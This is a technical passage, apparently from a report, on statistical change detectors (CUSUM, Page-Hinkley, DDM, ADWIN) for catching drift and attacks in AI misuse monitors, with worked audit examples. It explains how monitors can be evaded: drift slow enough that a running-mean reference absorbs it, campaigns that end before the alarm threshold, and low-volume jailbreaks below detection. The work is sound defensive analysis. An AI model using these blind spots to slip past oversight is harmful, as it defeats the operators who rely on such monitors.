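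The same trace shows what k and h do. With k = 0, S passes 4 at the sixth value, three items sooner. With k = 1, it has only reached 1.5 by the ninth. A threshold of 3 would have brought the alarm forward to the eighth value, and a threshold of 5 would have needed at least one more item. A low allowance or threshold also means more false alarms, because chance alone can carry the sum over the line. (The average run length grows roughly exponentially with h, so a modest increase in the threshold buys a lot of quiet.)

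MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter tied to a software package for data streams, recommends setting k to half the change to be detected and gives 3 to 5 as typical values of h. Setting k this way requires the operator to choose a size of change in advance, and CUSUM is optimal only for that size. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three ways to choose it: the smallest change that could occur, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The last seems the most sensible for a misuse classifier, though the operator has to consider how much harm different failures would do.

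An allowance of zero (k = 0) can work if the stream is short. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, run CUSUM inside a single prompt to find jailbreak text that an attacker's software has added to the end. They track the model's uncertainty about the next token and use k = 0 in their main experiments. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the flags fell inside the added text. On an endless stream, k = 0 would be a poor choice because nothing steadily lowers the sum. Even on normal data, random variation would push it past a threshold of 4 within a few dozen items.

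### Flags, errors and falling rates

Flags and the errors an audit finds are yes/no outcomes. The recursion still applies, with x_t equal to 1 or 0. If the rate of 1s is p0 in the reference traffic and the operator wants to detect a rise to p1, each 1 adds log(p1/p0) to the sum and each 0 adds log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), a small negative number.

The hypothetical service described earlier handles 10,000 items a day and raises about 140 flags, so p0 = 0.014. Its operator wants to know if that rate doubles to 0.028. Each flag adds 0.693 to the sum and each unflagged item subtracts 0.0143, so about 48 unflagged items cancel one flag. The sum tends to rise when the flag rate is above the break-even rate of about 2.02%, or 202 flags a day, and keeps falling back to zero when it is below.

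Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, use a plainer version for a stream of errors, where e_t is 1 if the classifier got item t wrong:

S_t = max( 0, S_(t−1) + e_t − p0 − δ )

This is the same detector on a different scale. For the service's flags, p0 + δ would equal the break-even rate of 0.0202, so the allowance δ would be about 0.006. Data on errors comes only from audits, though, so if reviewers can label 200 items a day, the sum advances 200 steps a day instead of 10,000.

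If labels are available, the monitor's scores can make each label more informative. Franck and colleagues designed a CUSUM that tests whether a model's probabilities are still accurate, meaning that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are positive. It compares the hypothesis that the scores are right with a specific alternative, for example that the true odds are now double what the scores imply. Under that alternative, a harmful item scored at 0.1 adds about 0.6 to the sum, while a harmful item scored at 0.9 adds only 0.05. A harmful item scored far below the monitor's threshold is strong evidence that something has changed, but a plain count of errors would give it no more weight than one scored just below the threshold.

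All of these sums respond only to increases. To catch decreases too, Page ran a second sum with the signs reversed and raised an alarm when either sum crossed its threshold. When half of the service's attackers switch to a new jailbreak, flags drop, and only the second sum could respond. Neither sum could respond to the silent jailbreak.

### Page-Hinkley and the running mean

CUSUM as described so far needs a reference mean from somewhere. Page-Hinkley, in its usual machine-learning form, calculates one as it goes along:

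m_t = the sum, for i from 1 to t, of ( x_i − x̄_i − δ )

alarm when m_t − min(m_1, ..., m_t) > λ

Here x̄_i is the mean of the first i values, δ serves as the allowance k, and λ is the alarm threshold. Replacing x̄_i with a known mean μ0 gives CUSUM. If a new value takes the total to a new low, the gap between the total and its minimum is zero. Otherwise the minimum stays the same and the gap changes by x_t − μ0 − δ. This is the CUSUM recursion with its reset, provided the starting total of zero counts as the first low. On the nine-value trace with a known mean of 0, the total falls to −1.6 at the third value and rises to 2.9 at the ninth, a gap of 4.5 as before.

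With the running mean and δ = 0.5, the result is very different:

| Item | Value | CUSUM, known mean of 0 | Running mean | Page-Hinkley, running mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
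| 9 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Page-Hinkley ends at about 0.9, far below 4. The high values have pulled the running mean up to 0.82, so the ninth value, 1.2, is only 0.38 above that mean and counts as evidence against a change. Franck and colleagues think it more reasonable to leave the current value out of the mean, as similar methods in quality control do. On this trace, that would raise the final figure to about 1.7, which is still far too low.

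The main problem is that the trace starts with only three normal values. With 30 more in front, averaging 0 and leaving the statistic at zero, Page-Hinkley reaches 3.8 at the original ninth value, just short of an alarm. With 100 more, it reaches 4.3 and raises the alarm at the same item as CUSUM. CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, waits for 30 items by default before it allows an alarm.

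A short history does more than delay the alarm, because it also sets a deadline. If n normal items come before a lasting rise of size Δ, then after j more items the running mean has absorbed a fraction j/(n + j) of the rise. The average item now adds Δ·n/(n + j) − δ to the statistic, and this turns negative once j exceeds n(Δ/δ − 1). From then on the evidence drains away, even though the change is still there. The highest point that the statistic reaches on average is about

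n ( Δ·ln(Δ/δ) − Δ + δ )

If the mean rises by 1 after n normal items and δ = 0.5, the deadline for detecting the change is n items later, when the test statistic peaks at about 0.19n. An alarm threshold of 4 therefore requires at least 21 normal items before the change. With fewer, the statistic reaches the threshold only if random variation pushes it higher.

CapyMOA's default settings are δ = 0.005 and λ = 50. If the service's flag rate doubles, it rises by 0.014, which by the formula gives a peak of about 0.0054n. The detector therefore needs roughly 9,200 normal items before the change to reach 50, which is most of a day's traffic. If the operator restarted it at midnight and the flag rate doubled at noon, the statistic would on average peak at about 27 and then fall. The defaults are in the units of the data, so they can be reasonable for one signal and unsuitable for another. Franck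 and colleagues remark that the drift literature hardly discusses how much the process varies, whereas quality control practitioners set both constants in multiples of the standard deviation.

A detector's name does not reliably indicate which mean it uses, so anyone comparing published results has to check the formula. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) includes a "Page-Hinkley" baseline that applies Page's recursion to standardised values, with one sum for rises and another for falls. Quality-control engineers would call this a two-sided CUSUM.

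### Slow drift and the choice of reference

A running mean performs worst when change is gradual, which is common in monitored traffic as new habits or attack techniques spread from user to user. Suppose a detector has processed 1,000 normal items, and the average score then rises steadily by 0.8 standard deviations over the next 4,000 items and stays there. This example ignores chance variation and uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4.

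With a frozen reference mean, the gap between the score and the reference exceeds the allowance 2,500 items into the drift, and the sum reaches 4 about 200 items later. A running mean follows the drift upward and reaches 0.32 by the time the drift ends. The gap peaks at 0.48 at that point and then shrinks. It never exceeds the allowance, so the statistic never starts to build up.

A longer history mostly fixes this. If 10,000 normal items come before the change, the running mean moves so slowly that the alarm comes only about 330 items later than with a frozen reference. But some implementations deliberately shorten the history. CapyMOA has a default forgetting factor of 0.9999. Franck and colleagues discuss the same default in an older library and find it unclear how the factor is meant to enter the calculation. If it discounts old values in the mean, the reference covers roughly the last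 10,000 items. Any steady drift of less than δ per 10,000 items would then go undetected for as long as it lasted, so an attacker who knew this could avoid detection by introducing changes slowly enough.

Freezing the reference avoids the problem. Alshaalan and Rodrigues take their reference from the system prompt, the instructions that come before every user's message, so nothing a user types can change it. For a monitor, the natural choice is a stretch of traffic from soon after launch, ideally one that reviewers have audited. Even with a frozen reference, gradual change takes longer to detect than a jump. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) tested a different kind of detector, which updates probabilities, on an event rate that climbed from 10 to 40 over 50 observations. The first signal came after about 23 observations on average, when the rate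 had more than doubled.

A frozen reference eventually goes out of date. After a harmless change, such as the arrival of many users who write in a new language, the sum will climb to the threshold again after every reset, so the operator needs a new reference. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes a cycle in which the operator estimates the mean with the detector off, switches it on, and after an alarm re-estimates the mean from the data since the estimated change. *What Changed?* (2026), a study of drift detectors, likewise moves its reference to the post-change data after each alarm. For a safety monitor, the audit should come before the new reference. If a new attack caused the alarm and the operator updates the reference without an audit, the detector will treat the attack as normal.

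### How the detectors fail

Both detectors need an accurate reference mean, but one estimated from a small sample can be wrong by chance. The mean of 25 standardised values is typically off by 0.2, compared with 0.05 for 400 values. If the reference mean is 0.2 too low, an allowance of 0.5 is effectively 0.3, and false alarms become much more common. If it is 0.2 too high, the detector misses shifts it should catch.

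Reference traffic may also contain what the detector is supposed to find. In *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring*, replacing 5% of the reference sample with abnormal data put the estimated rate at 10.48 when the true rate was 10. The effect can be worse for rare events. If the service recorded its reference during an attack campaign, when 2% of items were flagged rather than the usual 1.4%, a detector built to catch a doubling would have a break-even rate of about 2.9%. A real doubling of the true base rate, to 2.8%, would fall below that, so the detector's statistic would not trend upward. Alshaalan and Rodrigues guard against stray values by using the median instead of the mean, with a matching measure of spread. That works for scores but not for flags, because their median is zero.

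The assumed distributions can be wrong too. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up, based on 33 measurements per token. A version that treated the measurements as independent and normally distributed took 41 tokens to react, while a version with a learned score took 11 to 13. These figures cover only the cases that the detectors caught, which was less than a third. Itkin attributes the slower reaction to the sum accumulating noise instead of signal when the distributions are wrong. However, most of the improvement came from a better score for each token, not from the way the scores were added up.

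Correlated items are a more serious problem for monitors, because real traffic comes in bursts. MOA describes the usual assumption of independence as dubious or "patently false" in many streams. In an extreme case, each conversation contributes ten items with practically the same score. A conversation that scores 0.9 standard deviations above average is common, since about 18% score at least that high. But each of its ten items adds 0.4 to the sum, and the total of 4 is enough for an alarm. Flags have the same problem. If one persistent user makes six requests in a row and all are flagged, they add 4.2 to the service's sum. With a threshold of 4, this would raise an alarm even if the rest of the traffic hadn't changed.

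Operators can reduce correlation between samples by counting each conversation or user once, or by averaging. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* gives its baseline detector the means of blocks of 100 samples. It also chose the allowance and threshold by running the detector on 20 recordings without changes, separate from the test data, so these settings account for any correlation in those recordings. With blocks of this size, the detector can locate the start of a change only to within 100 samples.

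Daily cycles are also a form of correlation, over a longer period. Suppose scores average 0.6 standard deviations above the weekly mean by day and 0.6 below it by night. With an allowance of 0.5, each daytime item adds an average of 0.1 to the sum, so 5,000 daytime items add 500, far above a threshold of 4. The detector would raise an alarm every morning, and the operator would soon stop reading them. Raising the allowance above 0.6 stops these alarms but hides real shifts of a similar size. It is better to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, or to track whole days, although the detector then responds more slowly.

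*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that Page-Hinkley can fail when a change affects only the spread or shape of the data, leaving the mean unchanged. For example, if a monitor became overconfident and scored half of its items higher and the other half lower, its average score could stay the same.

CUSUM can also miss a change that ends before the sum reaches the alarm threshold. A shift of size Δ that lasts for W items adds only about (Δ − k)·W to the sum. Minato and colleagues tested this on a classifier that relearns continuously, so its errors jump at a change and then fall as it adapts. With an alarm threshold of 25, CUSUM missed 8% of changes when the error rate jumped by about 0.33 but 96% when it jumped by 0.50, because the classifier recovered faster from the larger jump. With a threshold of 50, it detected almost no changes. A safety monitor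 that stays fixed between updates won't recover this way, but an attack campaign can end just as quickly, so CUSUM may miss it even though harmful requests got through.

The last failure is that a shift smaller than the allowance may never raise an alarm, however long it lasts, because the average step is still negative and the sum keeps returning to zero. In the service, a permanent rise from 140 to 190 flags a day is below the break-even rate of 202, so any alarm would be largely due to chance. Lowering the allowance lets the detector catch smaller shifts, but the alarm threshold then has to go up to limit false alarms, and it can end up too high to be useful. *What Changed?* found this problem when it tuned several detectors until they raised no false alarms on unchanging data. Page-Hinkley managed that only at a threshold that made it miss every change in SEA, a standard family of artificial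 test streams in which the correct labels change halfway through.

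## Detection delay and false alarms against the length of a schedule

Raising a change detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Lengthening the interval in a fixed schedule similarly avoids unneeded updates but leaves a failing monitor in service for longer. To compare the two policies, an operator needs to know how long the detector runs between false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real change.

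### Measuring false alarms and delay

Let γ be the average run length, the mean number of items between false alarms. If the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm, the false-alarm rate is 1/γ, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. With 100 items a day, a γ of 10,000 means one false alarm every 100 days on average.

The gaps between false alarms vary a lot. In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) simulated a detector with a mean of 500 observations before a false alarm and a standard deviation of about 490. A standard deviation this close to the mean is typical of events that occur at random. For such events, the chance of at least one false alarm within H items is roughly 1 − e^(−H/γ), where γ is the mean number of items before a false alarm. With γ = 10,000 and 100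 items a day, that chance is about 10% in the first ten days and 97% over a year.

Some operators choose this probability instead of γ. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes software for tracking the results of surgery, sets a CUSUM threshold so that a hospital with one patient a day has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, which gives a γ of about 7,100 patients. A stream of 100 items a day would need a γ of about 710,000 items for the same yearly risk.

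The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per token or per answer. Itkin points out that a detector that checks every token could raise a false alarm at any of about 120 points in a 120-token chatbot answer. Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers therefore requires a false alarm rate near 1 in 10,000 per token.

Detection delay is harder to define because it depends on what happened before the change. If chance has pushed the CUSUM sum close to its threshold, the alarm will come quickly. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed using the worst case, which is the average delay under the moment of change and the earlier data that make it longest. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when the sum is at zero. Moshe Pollak later suggested averaging over the earlier data and taking the worst case only over the moment of change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*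 calls Lorden's measure pessimistic, but the measure gives the operator a figure that doesn't depend on chance fluctuations before the change.

### Why fewer false alarms cost so little

Lorden also worked out how the delay relates to γ. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) retraces the argument. If nothing has changed, a test that starts at one item and adds up log-likelihood ratios from there has at most an e^(−h) chance of ever reaching h. CUSUM amounts to starting a new test at every item and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches h. Lorden proved that if each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever raising a false alarm, the whole collection runs for at least γ items on average before one occurs. A threshold of h = ln γ is therefore high enough.

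After the change, each item adds I to the sum on average, where

I = sum over x of p1(x) · ln( p1(x) / p0(x) )

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the new distribution from the old one. (For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.) Climbing to ln γ in steps of I takes about

delay ≈ ln γ / I

Lorden showed that, as γ grows large, no detector with the same γ has a shorter worst-case delay than this. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same limit for Pollak's measure. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ. The proof assumes that the operator knows both distributions, and Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, warn that CUSUM loses this optimality when either assumed distribution is wrong.

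Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, halving the rate of false alarms adds only ln 2 / I to the delay. For normally distributed scores that rise by Δ standard deviations, I = Δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. With γ = 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 18 items for a rise of one standard deviation. Doubling γ raises the delay to 20 items, while halving the shift raises it to 74. Flammia and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for quantum computers, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length and the inverse square of the drift.

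By the same formula, doubling the information per item would halve the delay, which no reasonable change to the threshold can match. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Itkin's best hallucination detector took 11.5 tokens to react in the cases it caught, although its measurements carried enough information to react in about 1.3. The detector's score carried less than a quarter of that information, and recalibrating the score did not help.

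### An audit example

The following example is hypothetical. Reviewers label 100 randomly chosen items a day, and a CUSUM tracks how often the monitor's verdict was wrong. The error rate is normally 1%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 3%. Then

I = 0.03 · ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 · ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.01316

Most audits find no error under either rate, so each one carries little information. For γ = 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 9.21 / 0.01316, or about 700 audits, which is 7 days.

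If a schedule updates the monitor every T audits, the average wait after a change is T/2 audits. When nothing changes, the schedule makes one unneeded update every T audits. Setting γ = T gives both policies the same rate of unneeded updates, so only their delays differ.

According to the formula, the alarm's delay, ln(T)/I, equals the schedule's average delay, T/2, when T is about 1,060 audits, or 11 days. The schedule would have the shorter delay only when T is below that. A weekly schedule would have an average delay of 3.5 days, compared with 5.0 for the alarm, while a monthly schedule would average 15 days, compared with 6.1.

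That crossover is an artefact of the formula, which holds for very large γ and can be far off at the values operators would use. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* reports simulations of a chart for newborns in poor condition. Among first-time mothers, the chart ran for 1,730 births on average before a false alarm and took 710 to detect a rise from 0.6% to 0.9%. For the same case, the formula ln γ / I gives a detection delay of about 11,400 births.

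The error comes from the threshold. Setting it at ln γ guarantees a run length of at least γ, but the actual run length can be much longer. In the audit example, a threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.2 would produce a false alarm about once every 1.5 million audits, or once in 40 years. A threshold of about 4.3 is enough for the intended run length of 10,000 audits. Starting from zero, the sum reaches 4.3 if five errors turn up within about 65 audits, or eight within about 230.

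A better approximation comes from David Siegmund. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, give it for normally distributed data. Written in terms of evidence per item, it becomes

γ ≈ ( e^x − x − 1 ) / I0

delay ≈ ( x + e^(−x) − 1 ) / I

Here x is the threshold plus a small correction, because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. I0 is the average amount that an item subtracts from the sum before the change, ignoring resets, and is 0.00922 in the audit example. Once γ is chosen, the first formula can be solved for x, which then goes into the second. For the newborns this gives 704 births, close to the simulated 710. For the audits it gives about 270, or less than 3 days.

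| Average time between unneeded updates | Schedule: mean delay | Alarm: ln γ / I | Alarm: better approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 5.0 days | 1.0 day |
| 11 days | 5.3 days | 5.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 6.1 days | 1.9 days |
| 100 days | 50 days | 7.0 days | 2.7 days |

With the better approximation, the alarm has a shorter delay than the schedule at every length in the table. The alarm's figures assume the worst starting point, so the comparison slightly favours the schedule. Even the crudest possible detector, which raises an alarm at every audited error, would have a γ of 100 audits and a delay of 33, compared with a mean delay of 50 for a daily schedule.

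Even with the correction, the detection delay grows much more slowly than the average time between false alarms, γ, and smaller shifts take more audits to detect. Going from one false alarm every 100 days to a 5% chance of one in a year multiplies γ by about 70, but the delay only rises from 2.7 days to 5.9. If the error rate rises to 2% instead of 3%, a detector designed for that smaller rise needs about 670 audits instead of 270.

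### Where the schedule is faster

A schedule can still respond faster than an alarm if the shift is small or audits are scarce, because the audits between updates then provide very little evidence of the shift. For small shifts, the break-even point is near T × I = 0.7 under the better approximation. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, I is only 0.00019, so the alarm needs an interval of about 3,500 audits to break even. At 100 audits a day, a schedule with updates less than 35 days apart would respond faster than an alarm with the same rate of unneeded updates.

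The silent jailbreak described earlier falls between these cases. It raised the hypothetical service's overall error rate from 0.6% to about 1.1%. With 100 random audits a day and one false alarm every 100 days, the alarm would detect this in about 12 days. If the operator accepted one unneeded update a week, detection would take 2.7 days, compared with 3.5 for a weekly schedule. A better choice of what to audit would improve the alarm more than any change to the detector.

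### Adding the cost of updates

Matching the rates of unneeded updates keeps the comparison simple, but an operator can choose T and γ separately. The best choices depend on how the burden of an update compares with the harm of running an outdated monitor. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) measure both in misclassified queries, using the number an operator would accept to avoid one retraining. In one of their examples, five seconds of training count as much as 150 misclassifications.

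In the audit example, a convenient unit is the time between two audits, about 14 minutes. Let c be the cost of an update, measured as the number of audits' worth of stale running that would do equal damage. Let r be the rate of harmful changes per audit. The average costs per audit are then

schedule: c/T + rT/2

alarm: c/γ + r × delay + rc

The schedule pays for an update every T audits and for an average of T/2 stale audits after each change. The alarm policy pays for false alarms, for the detection delay after each change, and for the update that follows. Using ln γ / I for the delay, the costs are lowest at

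T* = √(2c/r) and γ* = cI/r

Suppose a harmful change comes every 90 days on average, so r = 1/9,000. If an update is as bad as five days of running a stale monitor, then c = 500 and the best schedule updates every 30 days. Its loss per audit is 0.333, against 0.157 for the alarm. If an update is only as bad as about five hours of running a stale monitor, then c = 20 and the best schedule updates every six days. The schedule then appears to do better, with a loss per audit of 0.067 against 0.076 for the alarm.

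The second result disappears with the better approximation, which lowers the alarm's cost to 0.109 for expensive updates and 0.030 for cheap ones. Over 90 days, the costs are equivalent to:

| Cost of one update | Best schedule | Best alarm: ln γ / I | Best alarm: better approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days of stale running (c = 500) | 30 days | 14 days | 10 days |
| 5 hours of stale running (c = 20) | 6.0 days | 6.9 days | 2.7 days |

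The formula for γ* is more accurate than the delay approximation it was derived from. For c = 500, it gives a γ of about 59,000, and the better approximation gives an optimum of about 60,000.

These figures do not include the cost of the audits. With cheap updates, the alarm saves the equivalent of about 53 minutes of stale running a day, so the schedule is the better choice if labelling 100 items costs the operator more than that. With expensive updates, the alarm saves about 5.4 hours a day, so it can remain the better choice even if labelling costs much more. A schedule also needs some labels to train each new monitor, so only the additional audits should count against the alarm.

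### When the numbers are wrong

These calculations assume that the detector achieves its intended γ, which requires knowing the normal error rate accurately. An estimate from 2,000 audits is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. If the true rate is 1.2% and the operator believes it is 1%, the average run length in the example falls from 10,000 audits to about 4,400. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same sensitivity, and they developed a detector that doesn't need the rate in advance.

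Darabi and colleagues tested how closely calibrated thresholds achieve their target run lengths. They simulated a neural network that estimates how a radio channel distorts a phone's signal, and ran a CUSUM on a label-free estimate of the network's error. The 135 test cases combined five runs, three noise levels, three amounts of monitoring data and three target run lengths. They set each threshold using 100 windows of normal data, each a short stretch of radio traffic.

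The detector met its target in 113 cases, including all 45 with the most noise but only 26 of the 45 with the least. When there was little noise, most of the variation came from the network's own errors, which were occasionally very large. These large errors were more common than the calibration allowed for. In the worst case, the run length was a fifth of the target.

A second calibration method, which took the observed extremes into account, met the target in 128 cases, and in all 135 with 200 windows of normal data. Its detection delay was longer, by a median of 22% in the run where the team measured it. The targets were modest, at 50 to 200 windows. An operator who wants a γ of 10,000 has to predict much rarer extremes, so a few hundred normal items are unlikely to be enough. Darabi and colleagues also simulated independent windows, whereas a safety monitor's traffic comes in correlated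 bursts.

The operator also has to guess the size of the shift. The detector in the example is designed for a rise to 3%. If the error rate only reaches 2%, the delay is about 720 audits, slightly longer than the 670 for a detector designed for 2%. A rise to 1.5% takes about 1,800 audits, or 18 days, to detect. The operator can run several detectors side by side, each designed for a different rise, and act on the first alarm. To keep the same overall γ, each threshold must increase by the logarithm of the number of detectors. Using four detectors adds only about a day to the delay for a rise to 3%.

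Gradual change reduces the alarm's advantage more. Darabi and colleagues give a formula for the delay under steady drift, which ignores chance variation. If the error rate in the audits climbs from 1% to 3% over 30 days, the formula puts the alarm on day 23, when the rate has reached 2.5%. In simulations by Darabi and colleagues, alarms came earlier, at 70% to 94% of the calculated delay. A weekly schedule would have updated the monitor about three times by day 23, although each update would have used data in which the change was only partly complete.

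### When an update cannot repair the monitor at once

The cost formulas also assume that harmful changes are rare. If one came every nine days and an update cost as much as five days of running a stale monitor, the formula would give a schedule of one update every 9.5 days, at a cost of 1.05 per audit. Never updating would cost at most 1. The formula fails because it counts the same stale period more than once when several changes fall between updates. When changes are frequent, reducing the cost of each update matters more than choosing better between alarms and schedules.

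A change also has to last long enough to justify a response. Darabi and colleagues calculate a break-even duration for each repair from its cost and how long it takes. If retraining takes a week and costs as much as running a stale monitor for five days, an attack must continue for at least 12 days after the alarm for retraining to be worthwhile. The operator would do better to block a shorter attack some other way.

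Retraining latency adds the same delay to both policies, so it shrinks the alarm's relative advantage. Without latency, the delay is 1.0 day for an alarm matched to a weekly schedule and 3.5 days for the schedule. If building, testing and releasing a new monitor takes a week, the delays become 8.0 days and 10.5 days. An operator with that latency may gain more from speeding up releases than from installing a change detector.

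The new monitor may also be no better than the old one. When Darabi and colleagues let their network keep training on unlabelled data, its error after 200 steps was 1.2 to 5.4 times as high as before. An acceptance test on fresh data rejected 91 of 147 attempted updates. Retraining on labelled audits should be safer, but the example assumes that every update fully repairs the monitor.

A fast alarm leaves little new data for retraining. After 270 audits at a 3% error rate, reviewers have found about eight errors, and the old error rate would have produced about three of those. That leaves roughly five examples of the new failure. Collecting 50 by random auditing would take 2,500 audits, or 25 days, however early the alarm came. On a weekly schedule, the first retraining after the change has the same shortage, but each later one can use the examples collected since.

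In *When to Retrain after Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) studied how long to wait after an alarm before retraining. Retraining too early can fit the model to noise, while waiting keeps the outdated model in use. They retrained three kinds of model on 128, 512 or 2,048 new samples, using data from motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. No single sample size worked on every dataset. For a small neural network, 512 samples gave the best accuracy on the chemical plant and the worst on motion capture.

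The paper's own method, CALIPER, uses the data to determine when to retrain. It checks whether giving more weight to similar situations in the recent past improves predictions of the next value, and it starts retraining once that pattern is clear. It generally came close to or beat retraining on the best fixed amount of data. But the method relies on a stream in which each new value shows whether the last prediction was right. A safety monitor's traffic doesn't show this, so its operator would have to judge from labelled examples whether there are enough to retrain.

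## Change detectors that do not need known distributions

Exact CUSUM needs the data's distributions before and after a change, which an operator rarely knows. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, call this the main disadvantage of CUSUM and similar methods. Some alternatives compare recent data with older data from the same stream. Others convert the data into numbers that have a known distribution as long as nothing changes.

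### DDM

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, compares a classifier's error rate with its best past level. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for streams in which the correct label arrives after each prediction. After i items, let p_i be the share of errors so far, with standard deviation

s_i = √( p_i (1 − p_i) / i )

The detector records p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. When p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min, the detector issues a warning and starts storing items. At p_min + 3·s_min, it raises an alarm, and the operator trains a new classifier on the stored items. If the error rate falls back before reaching the alarm threshold, the warning counts as false.

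Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial streams, several of which reverse every correct label halfway through. On one of these, a neural network's final error rate was 1.9% with DDM and 48.9% without it. On census data that should contain no change, DDM never raised an alarm. However, a reversal of all labels is very easy to detect, and a safety monitor's error rate is more likely to rise slowly from 1% to 3%, as in the audit example.

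At rates that low, DDM is unreliable at the start. It relies on a normal approximation that Gama and colleagues consider adequate after 30 items. With a 1% error rate, the first 30 audits have about a 74% chance of containing no errors. The best past level and its standard deviation are then both zero, so the first error raises an alarm. Waiting for 100 items reduces that chance to 37%. *Concept Drift Detector Examples*, from the documentation of the Python library Menelaus, waits that long and replaces the 2 and 3 standard deviations with 7 and 10, which it describes as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily".

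A long history delays DDM's alarm, because p_i averages over every item since the start. Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 3% after 2,000 audits. Ignoring chance variation, DDM needs about 550 more audits to raise an alarm. If the rise comes after 10,000 audits, DDM needs about 1,080 more, compared with 270 for the CUSUM designed for this rise.

DDM also gives the operator no way to choose the average run length. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) makes this criticism of most drift detectors of the time. It points out that a report of five changes in 500 items is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector would report that many by chance. The detector it proposes compares a weighted average of recent errors with the long-run average, and sets its threshold to give the average run length the operator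 chooses. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) still found that drift detectors miss few changes but raise many false alarms.

Any detector that tracks only the total error rate will not detect a change in which misses rise and mistaken flags fall by the same number. Menelaus includes a method called Linear Four Rates that tracks the two kinds of error separately.

### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids DDM's long memory by dropping old data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from having to guess how fast their data change. The detector keeps a window of recent values and considers ways to split it into an older part with n0 values and a newer part with n1. In the simplest version, it raises an alarm if the two averages differ by at least

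ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with n = n0 + n1 and m = n0·n1 / n

It then drops the oldest values until no split shows such a difference. While the data are stable, the window grows, which lets the detector find smaller changes.

The formula assumes independent values between 0 and 1. Its main setting, δ, limits the probability of a false alarm at each check. Menelaus sets δ to 0.002 by default, which guarantees only about 500 checks between false alarms. The real figure is usually much higher because the formula is conservative.

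This caution makes ADWIN less sensitive to changes in rare errors. With 10,000 audits on each side of the split, ε is 4.2 percentage points, so ADWIN would miss a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%. A refined version accounts for the lower variance of rare errors. After 10,000 normal audits, it would detect the same rise in about 2,600 more, again ignoring chance variation. Implementations that correct less strictly for the number of splits are faster. ADWIN is better at detecting large changes in plentiful data, such as a monitor's scores on all traffic, than small changes in audited errors. Like Page-Hinkley, it misses changes that do not change the mean.

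One change can also set off several alarms. In Menelaus' example, which retrains a classifier at each ADWIN alarm, the shortened window still contained some old data, so the detector kept raising alarms until most of the old data was gone. An operator who retrained at every alarm would train the first replacement monitors on a mixture of old and new traffic.

### Comparing whole distributions

A two-sample test can detect changes that do not change the average. The operator keeps a window of reference traffic and a sliding window of recent traffic, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution.

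The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the usual choice when each item has a single number, such as the monitor's score. It compares the share of scores below t in the two windows for every value of t, and its statistic is the largest gap. The test assumes independent items but no particular distribution. With 1,000 items in each window, a gap of about 6.1 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

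The silent jailbreak described earlier is damaging but makes up only 0.5% of traffic, so it can't create a gap of more than half a percentage point. To detect a gap that small, each window would need about 150,000 items, or 15 days of traffic.

For text or activations, the operator can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two items are. If x and x′ are random reference items and y and y′ are random recent ones, then

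MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2·E k(x, y)

where E stands for the average. If the two windows come from the same distribution, items are as similar across windows as within them, and the result is zero. With a suitable ("characteristic") kernel it is zero only in that case, as *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) explains. In principle the test can therefore detect any change in the recorded data.

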